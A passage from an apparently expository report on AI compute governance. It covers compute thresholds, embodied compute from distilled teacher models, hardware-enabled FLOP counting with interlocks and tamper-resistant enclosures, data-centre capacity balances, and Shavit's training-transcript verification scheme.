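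The two sides' proposed remedies have become more similar. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a threshold that selects the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests of relevant abilities. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, perhaps by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

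A threshold that moves with the frontier keeps the number of evaluations manageable, but a model that falls below it can still be dangerous. If this year's best model can help someone make a weapon, a small developer may be able to build an equally capable one in two years, when a model like that would no longer be among the top 20. Erben and colleagues answer that the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, which the threshold would not have flagged.

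Erben and colleagues also suggest using test scores to catch false reports, by investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The 41-fold spread limits this method, because a developer that reported a third of its true compute would look three times as efficient as its peers, which would not stand out.

### Does counting ancestors improve the prediction?

All these results count a model's own training compute, and sometimes that of the base model whose weights it inherited, but not the compute used to train its teachers. This can make a distilled model look remarkably efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. If the teacher took 100 units, DistilBERT used 3 but embodied at least 103, and the embodied figure is a much better guide to its performance.

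The 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a 15% score has the same problem. Mertens and colleagues compare Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. With that included, Minitron embodies almost six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, for nearly the same score.

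Teacher models may also partly explain why some developers get more from the same compute, an ability the paper's title calls "secret sauce". Mertens and colleagues list them among the possible explanations. Their highest estimates are for Nvidia and Microsoft, which appear to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what synthetic data can do. Some of the two companies' apparent efficiency may come from compute that went into other models.

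Embodied compute can also overstate what a model can do. A model with 10 million parameters could train on the outputs of the most powerful model in the world and still be unable to follow a conversation. One study that Erben and colleagues cite suggests that reasoning improves markedly above about 1.6 billion parameters. They also note that merging two models doesn't add their abilities together, even though it adds their compute. They exclude the compute used to train teacher models from their count because nobody can reliably say how much of it reached the student.

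Embodied compute may work better as a rough upper limit on a model's abilities than as a prediction of them. Epoch AI observes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing abilities but doesn't let a developer exceed them with the same compute. A model distilled from a powerful teacher could be anywhere from useless to almost as good as the teacher, but one descended only from small models is unlikely to be dangerous.

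Data on existing models could show how much ancestors matter. Let C be the compute of a model's own training run, E its embodied compute and Y the log-odds of its test score:

Y = k + β log C + γ log(E/C)

If γ is zero, the ancestors' compute adds nothing to the prediction. If γ equals β, the last two terms combine into β log E, and embodied compute is the right measure. A value in between would mean that inherited compute counts, but less than the model's own training compute. Inherited weights and teachers should have separate terms, because a fine-tuned model keeps most of what its base model learned, while a student's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher.

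Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, so researchers would mainly need to add each model's parents and teachers. They should fit the equation to some families of models and test it on others, since models in the same family resemble each other. They would also have to count only the ancestors that a developer deliberately used, because counting the ancestry that models share through web text would give almost all recent models nearly the same E.

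Researchers would also have to run the test with and without the developer effects. In the comparison of Flan-UL2 with Minitron, the original equation attributes the whole efficiency gain to industry-wide progress and Nvidia's skill, in roughly equal parts, so none of it is attributed to Minitron's parent model. Private teacher models are another obstacle, because their compute is often unknown.

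An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could save copies of one teacher after 1, 10 and 100 units of training compute, have each copy generate the same amount of text, and train identical students on the three sets. If the students' scores rose as steeply with the teacher's compute as with their own, the compute used to train ancestor models should count in full. Repeating this with students of several sizes would show where a small model stops benefiting from a better teacher.

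Until someone has such results, a regulator would do better to consider the compute used to train the model, including any weights it inherited, separately from the compute used to train its largest teacher, rather than adding the two together. A high figure for the teacher would be a reason to test the model, but not evidence that it is dangerous.

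## Counting operations on the chip

Training compute figures currently come from developers' own estimates. A trusted counter in the hardware could replace much of the estimating, but counting each chip's operations separately would not give a model's embodied compute. Thousands of chips share the work of training one model, and the data they start from may embody compute from earlier models. The most complete hardware design therefore sends a record of past computation with the data from chip to chip.

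### A trusted processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to AI chips. The original concept came from Dalrymple, who also devised compute graph size.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that observes the AI chip's work and signs claims about it. The enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory to keep the owner from interfering with them. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be public so that a rival company or government can check it for hidden means of spying or control. The AI chip's design could stay secret.

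*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a component called the interlock. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, and adds a code that lets the receiver check who sent the data and whether anyone changed it on the way. Without that check, a developer could replace the record attached to the data with one that showed less compute.

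A receipt is a signed record of how much computation went into a piece of data. Guarantee processors can combine receipts and remove details. If three chips contributed 4, 5 and 6 units of compute to a model, a detailed receipt would list all three figures, a shorter one would give only the total of 15, and the shortest would show only that the total is below 20. The shortest receipt reveals the least about the developer's methods, but developers would still need to keep the detailed receipts to identify shared ancestors.

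### The count step by step

Petrie and Aarne's method for counting FLOP across a cluster has five steps:

1. The operator turns each AI chip off, waits long enough for its memory to clear, and turns it on again. Otherwise, results left over from earlier work could enter the new job uncounted.
2. The chip's interlock creates a new session ID for itself and sets the counter for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock first sends its entire log. This lists every source that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
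4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, the interlock keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When data leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed copy of the log.

The log has a separate entry for each source because chips send results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. The chips performed only 3,000 operations, and separate entries give the right answer:

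| Step | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Keeping the higher count works because each counter only goes up. If one log lists 2,000 operations for chip A and another lists 2,500, the 2,500 already include the 2,000, so the higher number covers both. This is how the chips apply the rule that shared ancestry counts only once.

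A chip can keep computing while it sends a long message, so the end of the message might depend on operations missing from the log sent before it. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to its own count in advance and stops the message if the chip exceeds that allowance. The allowance causes only a small fixed error, because receivers never add together two counts for the same source.

The method assumes that each interlock can determine how many operations its own chip performs. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's built-in performance counters, examining the programs it runs, or estimating from its power use. Power use is the hardest of these to falsify without physically changing the machine, but it is the least direct measure. A cap on compute needs figures accurate to a few per cent, which an estimate from power alone might not provide.

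### Why the total is an upper bound

The log counts all computation that *could* have influenced the data. If a chip performs 900 units of work for customers and then 100 units of training, its log records 1,000, because the interlock can't detect whether the customers' work affected the training. Every chip that receives data from this one copies the figure, so any overcount spreads.

Operators could keep the total close to the true figure by restarting chips between jobs. They would save the model's weights with a signed log, restart, and load both, so only the relevant history would carry over. But each restart creates new session IDs and makes the log longer. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If Meta had restarted every chip after each interruption, the log would have had about 7.5 million entries.

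The count can also be too low, because the work of a chip that sends no data is left out of every log. Suppose 100 chips each attempt a mathematics problem, and only the one that solves it sends its answer on for training. The log would include that chip's work and omit the other 99 attempts. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this possible exception in a footnote. The omission matters for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because developers discard much of what they generate and the European Commission counts discarded samples. Requiring every chip to report at the end of a job, even if it had produced nothing useful, would fix the problem.

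The log also does not distinguish between kinds of work. It includes recomputation done to save memory, which the European Commission excludes, and it would include safety tests run on the same chips. A regulator applying such exemptions would need to know what the operations were for.

### What the count would cost

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session ID and 12 bytes for its count, so a log of a million sources would take up about 30 MB. They consider this insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes of data. The log has to precede every message, so it would add about 3% to a 1 GB message but double the size of a 30 MB one. For large clusters, they suggest that some chips could combine the entries for a whole group. This would save space but make it harder to recognise shared ancestors later.

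Encryption costs more the closer the interlock is to the processor, because more data passes through it. Petrie and Aarne estimate 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. An H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second. The share of its computing power needed for encryption would be:

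(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

Encrypting all traffic between the processor and its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. These figures cover only the arithmetic, which separate encryption hardware could do instead.

A log of every operation, with its inputs and outputs, would show what the computation was for, but it would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs 10 kernels (small programs) per second and that each run takes 1 KB to describe. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then produce 1 GB of logs per second, or about 7.8 million GB over a 90-day training run.

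Ten kernels per second is probably much too low. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a test with a program that imitates a language model generating text. The program launched about 181 kernels every 2.6 milliseconds, or nearly 70,000 per second. Training uses larger kernels that take longer, but even 1,000 per second would produce 100 GB of log per second across the cluster. Training repeats the same steps many times, so developers could compress the log heavily, but the guarantee processors would still have to analyse it piece by piece because none could store it all.

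Guarantee processors would also need to check that the declared operations happened. Petrie and Aarne suggest recalculating a random sample of the results, which would need a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If each false result had a 1 in 192 chance of being in the sample, a developer who falsified 1,000 results would escape detection about 0.5% of the time.

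### Data from outside

The weakest point of the design is data that enters the cluster without a receipt. All training runs need some, such as web pages, books and messages from users. But a developer could present the output of an earlier run as ordinary data and start a new log at zero.

One answer is to have an auditor check the data. The interlock would record each incoming file's size and hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would inspect the file, perhaps by sampling it, and sign a statement that includes its hash and says that people wrote it. An inspector could later compare the two hashes to confirm that the developer had used the file the auditor saw.

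This would work for a library of old books, but not for a recent web crawl. If 24% of pages contain AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, a random sample of 20 pages has a 99.6% chance of including at least one such page, so an honest auditor could not certify the crawl as human-written. The auditor could confirm only that it was an ordinary public crawl, which is enough under a rule that counts only the ancestors a developer deliberately used.

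The other answer is to enforce a delay. The interlock would accept a file only if an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded its hash some time before. Suppose the hardware stops every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be at least three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP could save the weights at the limit, wait three months, load them into a new run, and repeat. Petrie and Aarne calculate that this would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine restarts, so the waiting would take 27 months.

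Delaying incoming data by a few seconds might be enough to prevent developers from secretly splitting one job between two clusters running at the same time, because chips that train a model together exchange results constantly. The interlock could hold the data for that long if it had enough memory.

A delay helps enforce a cap but does not produce an accurate record. In the example, the log of the tenth run would still show 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the true figure. Text from a teacher model would also become acceptable once it was old enough, and the teacher's compute would then be left out of the count. Moving the date of Dalrymple's safe harbour forward would have the same effect.

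Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation or a long delay, as long as the interlock recorded how much. This limit could stop developers from smuggling in weights, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB at 16 bits each. But a million worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each take up only about 4 GB as text, and a student model could learn a lot from them. A limit low enough to prevent distillation would interfere with ordinary work.

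The problem would shrink as more chips used the system. Synthetic data and downloaded models made on chips with an interlock would come with receipts, leaving only data from people and from unequipped chips to explain.

Computation on data that leaves the system can also go uncounted. If the developer of the invented family exported F1 and F2 and averaged their weights on an ordinary computer, no interlock would detect the merger that produced M. An auditor with the detailed receipts for F1 and F2 could calculate M's total correctly, but only if they knew that M came from those models. Petrie and colleagues suggest keeping weights that exceed a cautious compute threshold on equipped chips. They also warn that a developer could train many models separately and use them as parts of one larger system, which the chips could not easily detect.

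### What current chips can prove

Some of the necessary technology is already sold as confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on rented machines without exposing their data to the operator. It includes attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it is or what it has done.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how customers can check the hardware and software of a server with Blackwell chips. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip, where software can't read it. When a customer starts a confidential program, the chip and the server's CPU produce signed reports on their hardware and software. Nvidia's attestation service compares these reports with reference values, and the customer releases passwords or model weights only if everything matches. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*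 (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a chip will also run only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed.

Attestation usually happens once, at start-up. It can prove that a genuine chip started a particular program, but not how many operations the chip then performed. To count those, the attested program has to keep its own records. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing systems like this. In EQTY Lab's version, the hardware signs a record of the software it starts with and of a temporary key. That key then signs any code and data the developer loads for training. An auditor with the full logs could check how a developer had trained a model, but the developer could still train another model without the software.

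Nvidia's chips also have performance counters. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the H100's counters track FLOP, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Engineers designed the counters for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering when the owner is dishonest, because the owner can access them through the firmware.

Today's chips also can't provide detailed counts while running in their protected confidential mode. Nvidia disables all of the H100's performance counters in its full confidential mode, since an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid found that the confidential mode switches off kernel profiling for a similar reason. Nvidia might be able to solve this with a firmware update that lets a security processor on the chip read the counters and sign only an occasional total, which would reveal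 much less than a constant stream of readings. Only Nvidia could make this change, because the chips reject firmware from anyone else.

Confidential computing also covers relatively few chips at a time. Nvidia's Blackwell systems support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink connections. At the CES 2026 trade show, Nvidia announced a system that encrypts all connections between 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, according to VentureBeat. The GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3 would have filled more than 200 such racks.

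A FLOP log also depends on knowing which chips can send data to each other. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers using several Blackwell chips can verify each chip's confidential mode, but attestation does not yet cover the settings of the switches that connect them.

Measurements suggest that encryption slows training by more than Petrie and Aarne's 3%. On a server with eight Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid found training 10–13% slower in confidential mode, entirely because of encrypted communication between chips. Text generation was only 1–3% slower with well-configured software. Tinfoil (2026), another confidential computing company, measured an 18–32% slowdown in training with different software. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate 5% in extra costs to comply with regulations, and 20% only with strong support from senior leaders.

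None of these products attaches a FLOP log to data. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which are only one possible input to the count. In April 2026 Ansari cited an earlier assessment that no on-chip mechanism had a functional prototype.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future AI chip. According to Ansari, each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them all. The blocks could limit how much a chip computes, but an allowance alone would not show which earlier results went into a model.

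### Keeping the owner out

Confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of a rented machine. In compute accounting, the person with a motive to cheat may own the machine, employ the technicians and have months to work on it. This makes physical attacks a central problem, but the security models of current products largely exclude them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 and noted that its security model does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside.

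An attacker may not need to touch the AI chip, since Nvidia's confidential mode relies on the CPU. Intel (2025) describes research from Georgia Tech and Purdue in which a device on the memory connection of Intel's recent server processors recorded encrypted data and helped decode some of it. The researchers also extracted attestation keys, which let them run work on Nvidia chips outside the protected environment while still passing attestation. Intel still treats such physical attacks as out of scope. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards, but not for a regulator, because the guards work for the company under inspection.

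Petrie and Aarne consider two kinds of enclosure:

- **Tamper-evident enclosures** show an inspector that someone has opened them. Special seals, locks and cameras might be enough, and developers could fit them to existing data centres.
- **Tamper-responsive enclosures** act immediately. Sensors, such as a fine mesh of conductors in the walls, detect a break-in and trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip, for example by sending excess voltage through it.

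Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use, because a developer could not secretly tamper with many chips. But tampering with one chip might be enough to falsify a FLOP log. A developer who controlled a single interlock could pass a model's weights through it and attach a new log with a much lower total. At 100 GB per second, the speed of a fast network card, 2 TB of weights would take 20 seconds. Inspectors could not detect this from the receipt alone, but they could still catch it by comparing logs, because the other chips' counters would show a large amount of work that no declared model accounted for.

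Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard for security modules. Enclosures for AI chips would be harder to build, because a single Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to get in to cool it. The chips also break down. In Meta's run, confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Operators would have to open enclosures for repairs, which could help them hide tampering, or include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

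Dalrymple originally imagined chips so secure that they could enforce agreed rules by themselves, without anyone knowing who owned them or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not be trusted that much. They expect inspectors would need to visit occasionally, and so would need a list of the chips' owners and locations.

### Trusting the manufacturer

Even a perfect enclosure would not help if the manufacturer had built in a weakness or kept copies of the private keys. A national regulator might accept Nvidia's assurances, but a foreign government would have more reason to doubt them. Outsiders can't easily check, because most of the H100's security system is proprietary and Nvidia has published few details. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of it from patents and intercepted communications between its parts.

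A public design for the guarantee processor would solve only part of this problem, because the factory could make something different. Petrie and Aarne suggest choosing finished chips at random and comparing scans of them with the published design. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers beside each AI chip, have all three do the same calculations, and accept the answer that at least two of them give. No manufacturer could then falsify the count on its own.

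The countries involved would also need an agreed list of genuine keys, or a government could present nonexistent chips as real. Each country that monitored the factory could publish its own list for the others to compare. Software updates pose a similar risk, because whoever controls them can change how the processor counts. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors accept an update only after a set number of parties have signed it.

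These precautions don't rule out a subtle flaw that a government's experts introduce while helping to design the system. Petrie and Aarne think it is very hard to protect against such flaws with confidence. Companies have less expertise than governments but may still try to cheat. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

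### Development costs and chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside organisation could develop a working interlock for $10 million to $100 million. They recommend building it into the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Cloud companies already replace this part with their own designs. However, NVLink traffic between chips in the same rack bypasses the controller, so the controller's log would probably have to treat the whole rack as one source.

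They divide the work into an enclosure, a guarantee processor, a system for recording operations, and software for checking the records. They estimate that this work would take about 42–82 person-years, plus 10 or more for sophisticated checks, such as whether a developer ran safety tests properly. Counting the FLOP behind an output is one of the simpler checks. If the components fit easily into existing machines, deployment could begin within two to four years. The person-year estimate does not include the cost of equipping the world's data centres.

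If chip designers had to build the system into new chips instead, it would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for protecting AI systems, also warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that outsiders can influence them only during the early design stages. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027 so it could go into the large data centres planned for this decade.

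Chips already in use could get part of the system sooner. A firmware update would be the quickest option, but attackers can sometimes defeat the signature check with a well-timed change in voltage. Operators could also replace a server's network controller or management module, or plug in another card. The management module is easy to swap, but it isn't on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. Any added part is easier to disconnect than one inside the chip.

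Older chips without a trusted counter would leave a gap in the accounting for years. Petrie and Aarne cite data showing that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that continued and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the older chips would provide about 8% of the total after three years. But they would still have all their computing power, enough to train models like today's, and anything they produced would reach the newer chips as outside data without a receipt.

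Regulators could assign models trained on such chips the most compute the chips could have performed. For example, 10,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 90 days could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who confirmed the number of chips and the dates could use that figure as an upper bound on the new compute in any model trained there. Regulators would need other records to count the compute used for the model's ancestors.

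## Checking developers' reports against a data centre's capacity

Most data centres will lack chips with trusted counters for years. Until then, an inspector can compare a developer's reports with the work its machines could have done. The inspector estimates how many operations the chips performed in a given period, then subtracts the operations in every declared job that passes a check. The remainder is computation that no verified job accounts for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

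### The smallest run an inspector could notice

The calculation applies the hardware-based formula for training compute to a whole data centre:

unexplained remainder = N × L × H × U − verified operations

Suppose 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2.592 × 10^6 seconds, so the total is:

10^5 × (2.592 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

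If the inspector has verified 9 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work, about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP is unexplained. That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's 30% tolerance is far too loose for this purpose, because if the estimated total could be wrong by 30%, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the unexplained compute could be anywhere from zero to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

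Measurement error therefore sets the size of the smallest undeclared run that an inspector could notice. For this data centre, the limits in FLOP are:

| Error in the estimated total | 30 days of records | A year of records |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 5% | 5.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The last column assumes that the error is the same every month. A 5% error in the verified operations would also add as much as 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the monthly uncertainty.

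Whether this check is accurate enough depends on the rule. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP would be easy to check here even with a 30% error, because a single run of that size would use most of the data centre's capacity for a year. Detecting a single run of 10^25 FLOP would require an error of less than 10% and a new balance every month.

### How hard were the chips working?

Inspectors can count chips and use electricity meters to see when servers are active, but utilisation is much harder to establish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. In the example, an inspector who assumed the chips ran at full speed would get a total of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving 1.7 × 10^26 unexplained, almost twice the verified work.

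One of Baker and colleagues' options is to assume that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently, and to convert them into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × best realistic utilisation)

A chip in the example could perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the declared 9 × 10^25 operations would take 62.5 million of the month's 72 million chip-hours, leaving 13% unexplained. If the inspector thinks a competent developer should reach 50%, the same operations should take only 50 million chip-hours, and the unexplained share rises to 31%. An honest developer with inefficient software could therefore look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector's side could help such a developer reach the expected efficiency.

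Another option is to measure electricity use. If each chip draws 600 watts and performs 6.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, it runs at about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 40% of its peak. Any error in the operations per joule produces the same percentage error in the total. Operations per joule vary with the number format, how much data moves to and from memory, the clock speed and the cooling. A few standard meters could measure a whole building, but the inspector would then have to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and other processors. Meters on individual chips would be more accurate, but a large data centre would need many thousands of them.

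An estimate from electricity includes recomputation done to save memory, which the European Commission does not count. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That ratio is high for a language model, since repeating the entire forward pass raises the number of operations by only a third. But much less recomputation could account for the difference in the 100,000-chip example. If it added 15% to the declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have performed 1.035 × 10^26, almost exactly the estimated total.

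A developer should therefore report two figures for each job, the number of operations the model's design requires and the number the chips performed. Baker and colleagues would also let the rules limit the ratio of these figures. Banning recomputation would simplify the accounting but make training substantially less efficient. Running a model for customers normally involves no recomputation, so the two figures should then agree.

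### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a chip is running from outside measurements, such as its power use over time. Baker and colleagues think it could distinguish training from serving customers, but consider it too coarse to check a detailed declaration. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone would be reliable against a government determined to mislead inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could measure known jobs on the same machines for comparison.

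Baker and colleagues also describe a finer version, in which the inspector compares the measured pattern of power and data traffic with the pattern that a declared job should produce. This could supplement the balance where utilisation is uncertain, since the pattern might change if a developer found a way to use its chips more efficiently than the inspector assumed.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical restriction. Operators could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model. An inspector looking for large training runs could then mostly ignore these groups. If they held 60% of the chips in the example, the balance would only have to cover 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 30% error would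 fall from 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

An embodied compute record can't leave out these groups, however. Serving customers and generating synthetic data use the hardware in almost the same way, but only the compute used for synthetic data adds to a later model's total, so the inspector would still need to know where the generated text went.

### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

The balance also depends on how well the inspector can verify the declared jobs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for training runs without giving the inspector a copy of the model. The scheme has four steps:

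1. At random moments, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that it holds in memory. The developer stores this snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips, reads their hashes, and asks for the transcript that explains each snapshot.
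4. The developer loads the transcript into a *trusted cluster*, a small set of chips that both sides have secured and disconnected from outside networks. The cluster repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. If 1,000 checkpoints divide the run evenly and the inspector repeats ten of the segments between them, the check takes about 1% of that compute. The inspector can then calculate the training compute from the transcript, which records the model's size and the amount of data it processed.

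The transcript also provides evidence about whether a model was built from earlier models. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate a run's initial weights with a known random-number program and a short starting number, so that the inspector can confirm the weights did not come from an earlier model. A fine-tuned model would need its base model's transcript too. Training data is harder to trace, because a transcript records the text but not which model wrote it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could account for synthetic data by providing the program that generated it, and an inspector could then regenerate a sample.

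Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Take a fleet of 100,000 H100s and a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP. A snapshot from before the run passes the threshold proves nothing, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs of at least twice that size. The second half of such a run would occupy about 3,800 chips at full speed for 30 days, or 3.8% of the fleet. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence of the run with a probability of about 3.6%, and the number of chips n needed for a 90% chance of finding the run is:

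n = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63 per month

That comes to roughly 770 chips a year. Inspectors would need to examine only about 60 a year for a threshold of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, but about 24,000 for a threshold of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Shavit also considered a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Checking that stock for runs at the 10^25 level would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

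Sampling can work without an accurate estimate of the data centre's total work, but it requires trustworthy firmware, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit would initially exempt some chips, because firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Work on those chips would remain in the unexplained part of the balance.

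### Experiments with training records

Shavit adapted the idea of repeating selected stretches of training from *proof-of-learning*, a method for showing who trained a model. Compute accounting needs stronger evidence, because it must show that a transcript describes the run that actually took place. Shavit left this as an open problem, and researchers have since tested partial solutions.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added further checks. According to Baker and colleagues, these include confirming that the initial weights and the order of the data are random, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data to the expected degree. They call these defences powerful but note that testing has been limited. Random ordering doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates new training data as it goes.

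Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that memory tests often miss undeclared extra data. They instead record a fingerprint of the weights at every update. Their software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of numbers to get a much smaller matrix, hashes that matrix, and adds the hash to a signed chain of records. The software then repeats randomly chosen updates to check that they produce the recorded results. The developer does most of the work, and the verifier checks the finished record.

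Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. That slowdown is close to the most that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would tolerate. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make machine-learning research more trustworthy. A rival government would have less reason than a scientific reader to trust their faster version, because it relies on protected software running on the developer's own machines.

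In smaller experiments, *SciCheck* (2026) found that complete verification of networks with 300,000 parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining them, because the checker has to train a full reference model. Repeating ten selected segments took only 0.38 seconds for a network that took 24.8 seconds to train. Committing to its records after each pass through the data also reduced the checkpoints the developer had to store for that network from 2,312 MB to 140 MB.

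*OVIG* (2026) uses signals from the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) to check selected parts of a run. It modelled the verification work and storage needed for a million steps of fine-tuning a small part of a 4-billion-parameter model. Exact replay would need 4.75 times as much work and almost 1,150 times as much storage as OVIG's method. These results suggest that sampling can be practical, but none of the experiments came close to the size of a frontier training run.

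Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing its private inputs, would avoid the need for a trusted cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given output, proofs that a developer carried out each training step, and proofs of some property of the training or its result. Only proofs of every step would establish how much computation a training run took. Such proofs are slow, and Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

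*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is much faster because it proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score. Generating the proof takes 41–59 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. These times don't depend on the number of training steps, so a verifier can't use the proof to estimate how much compute the developer used.

### Six kinds of evidence

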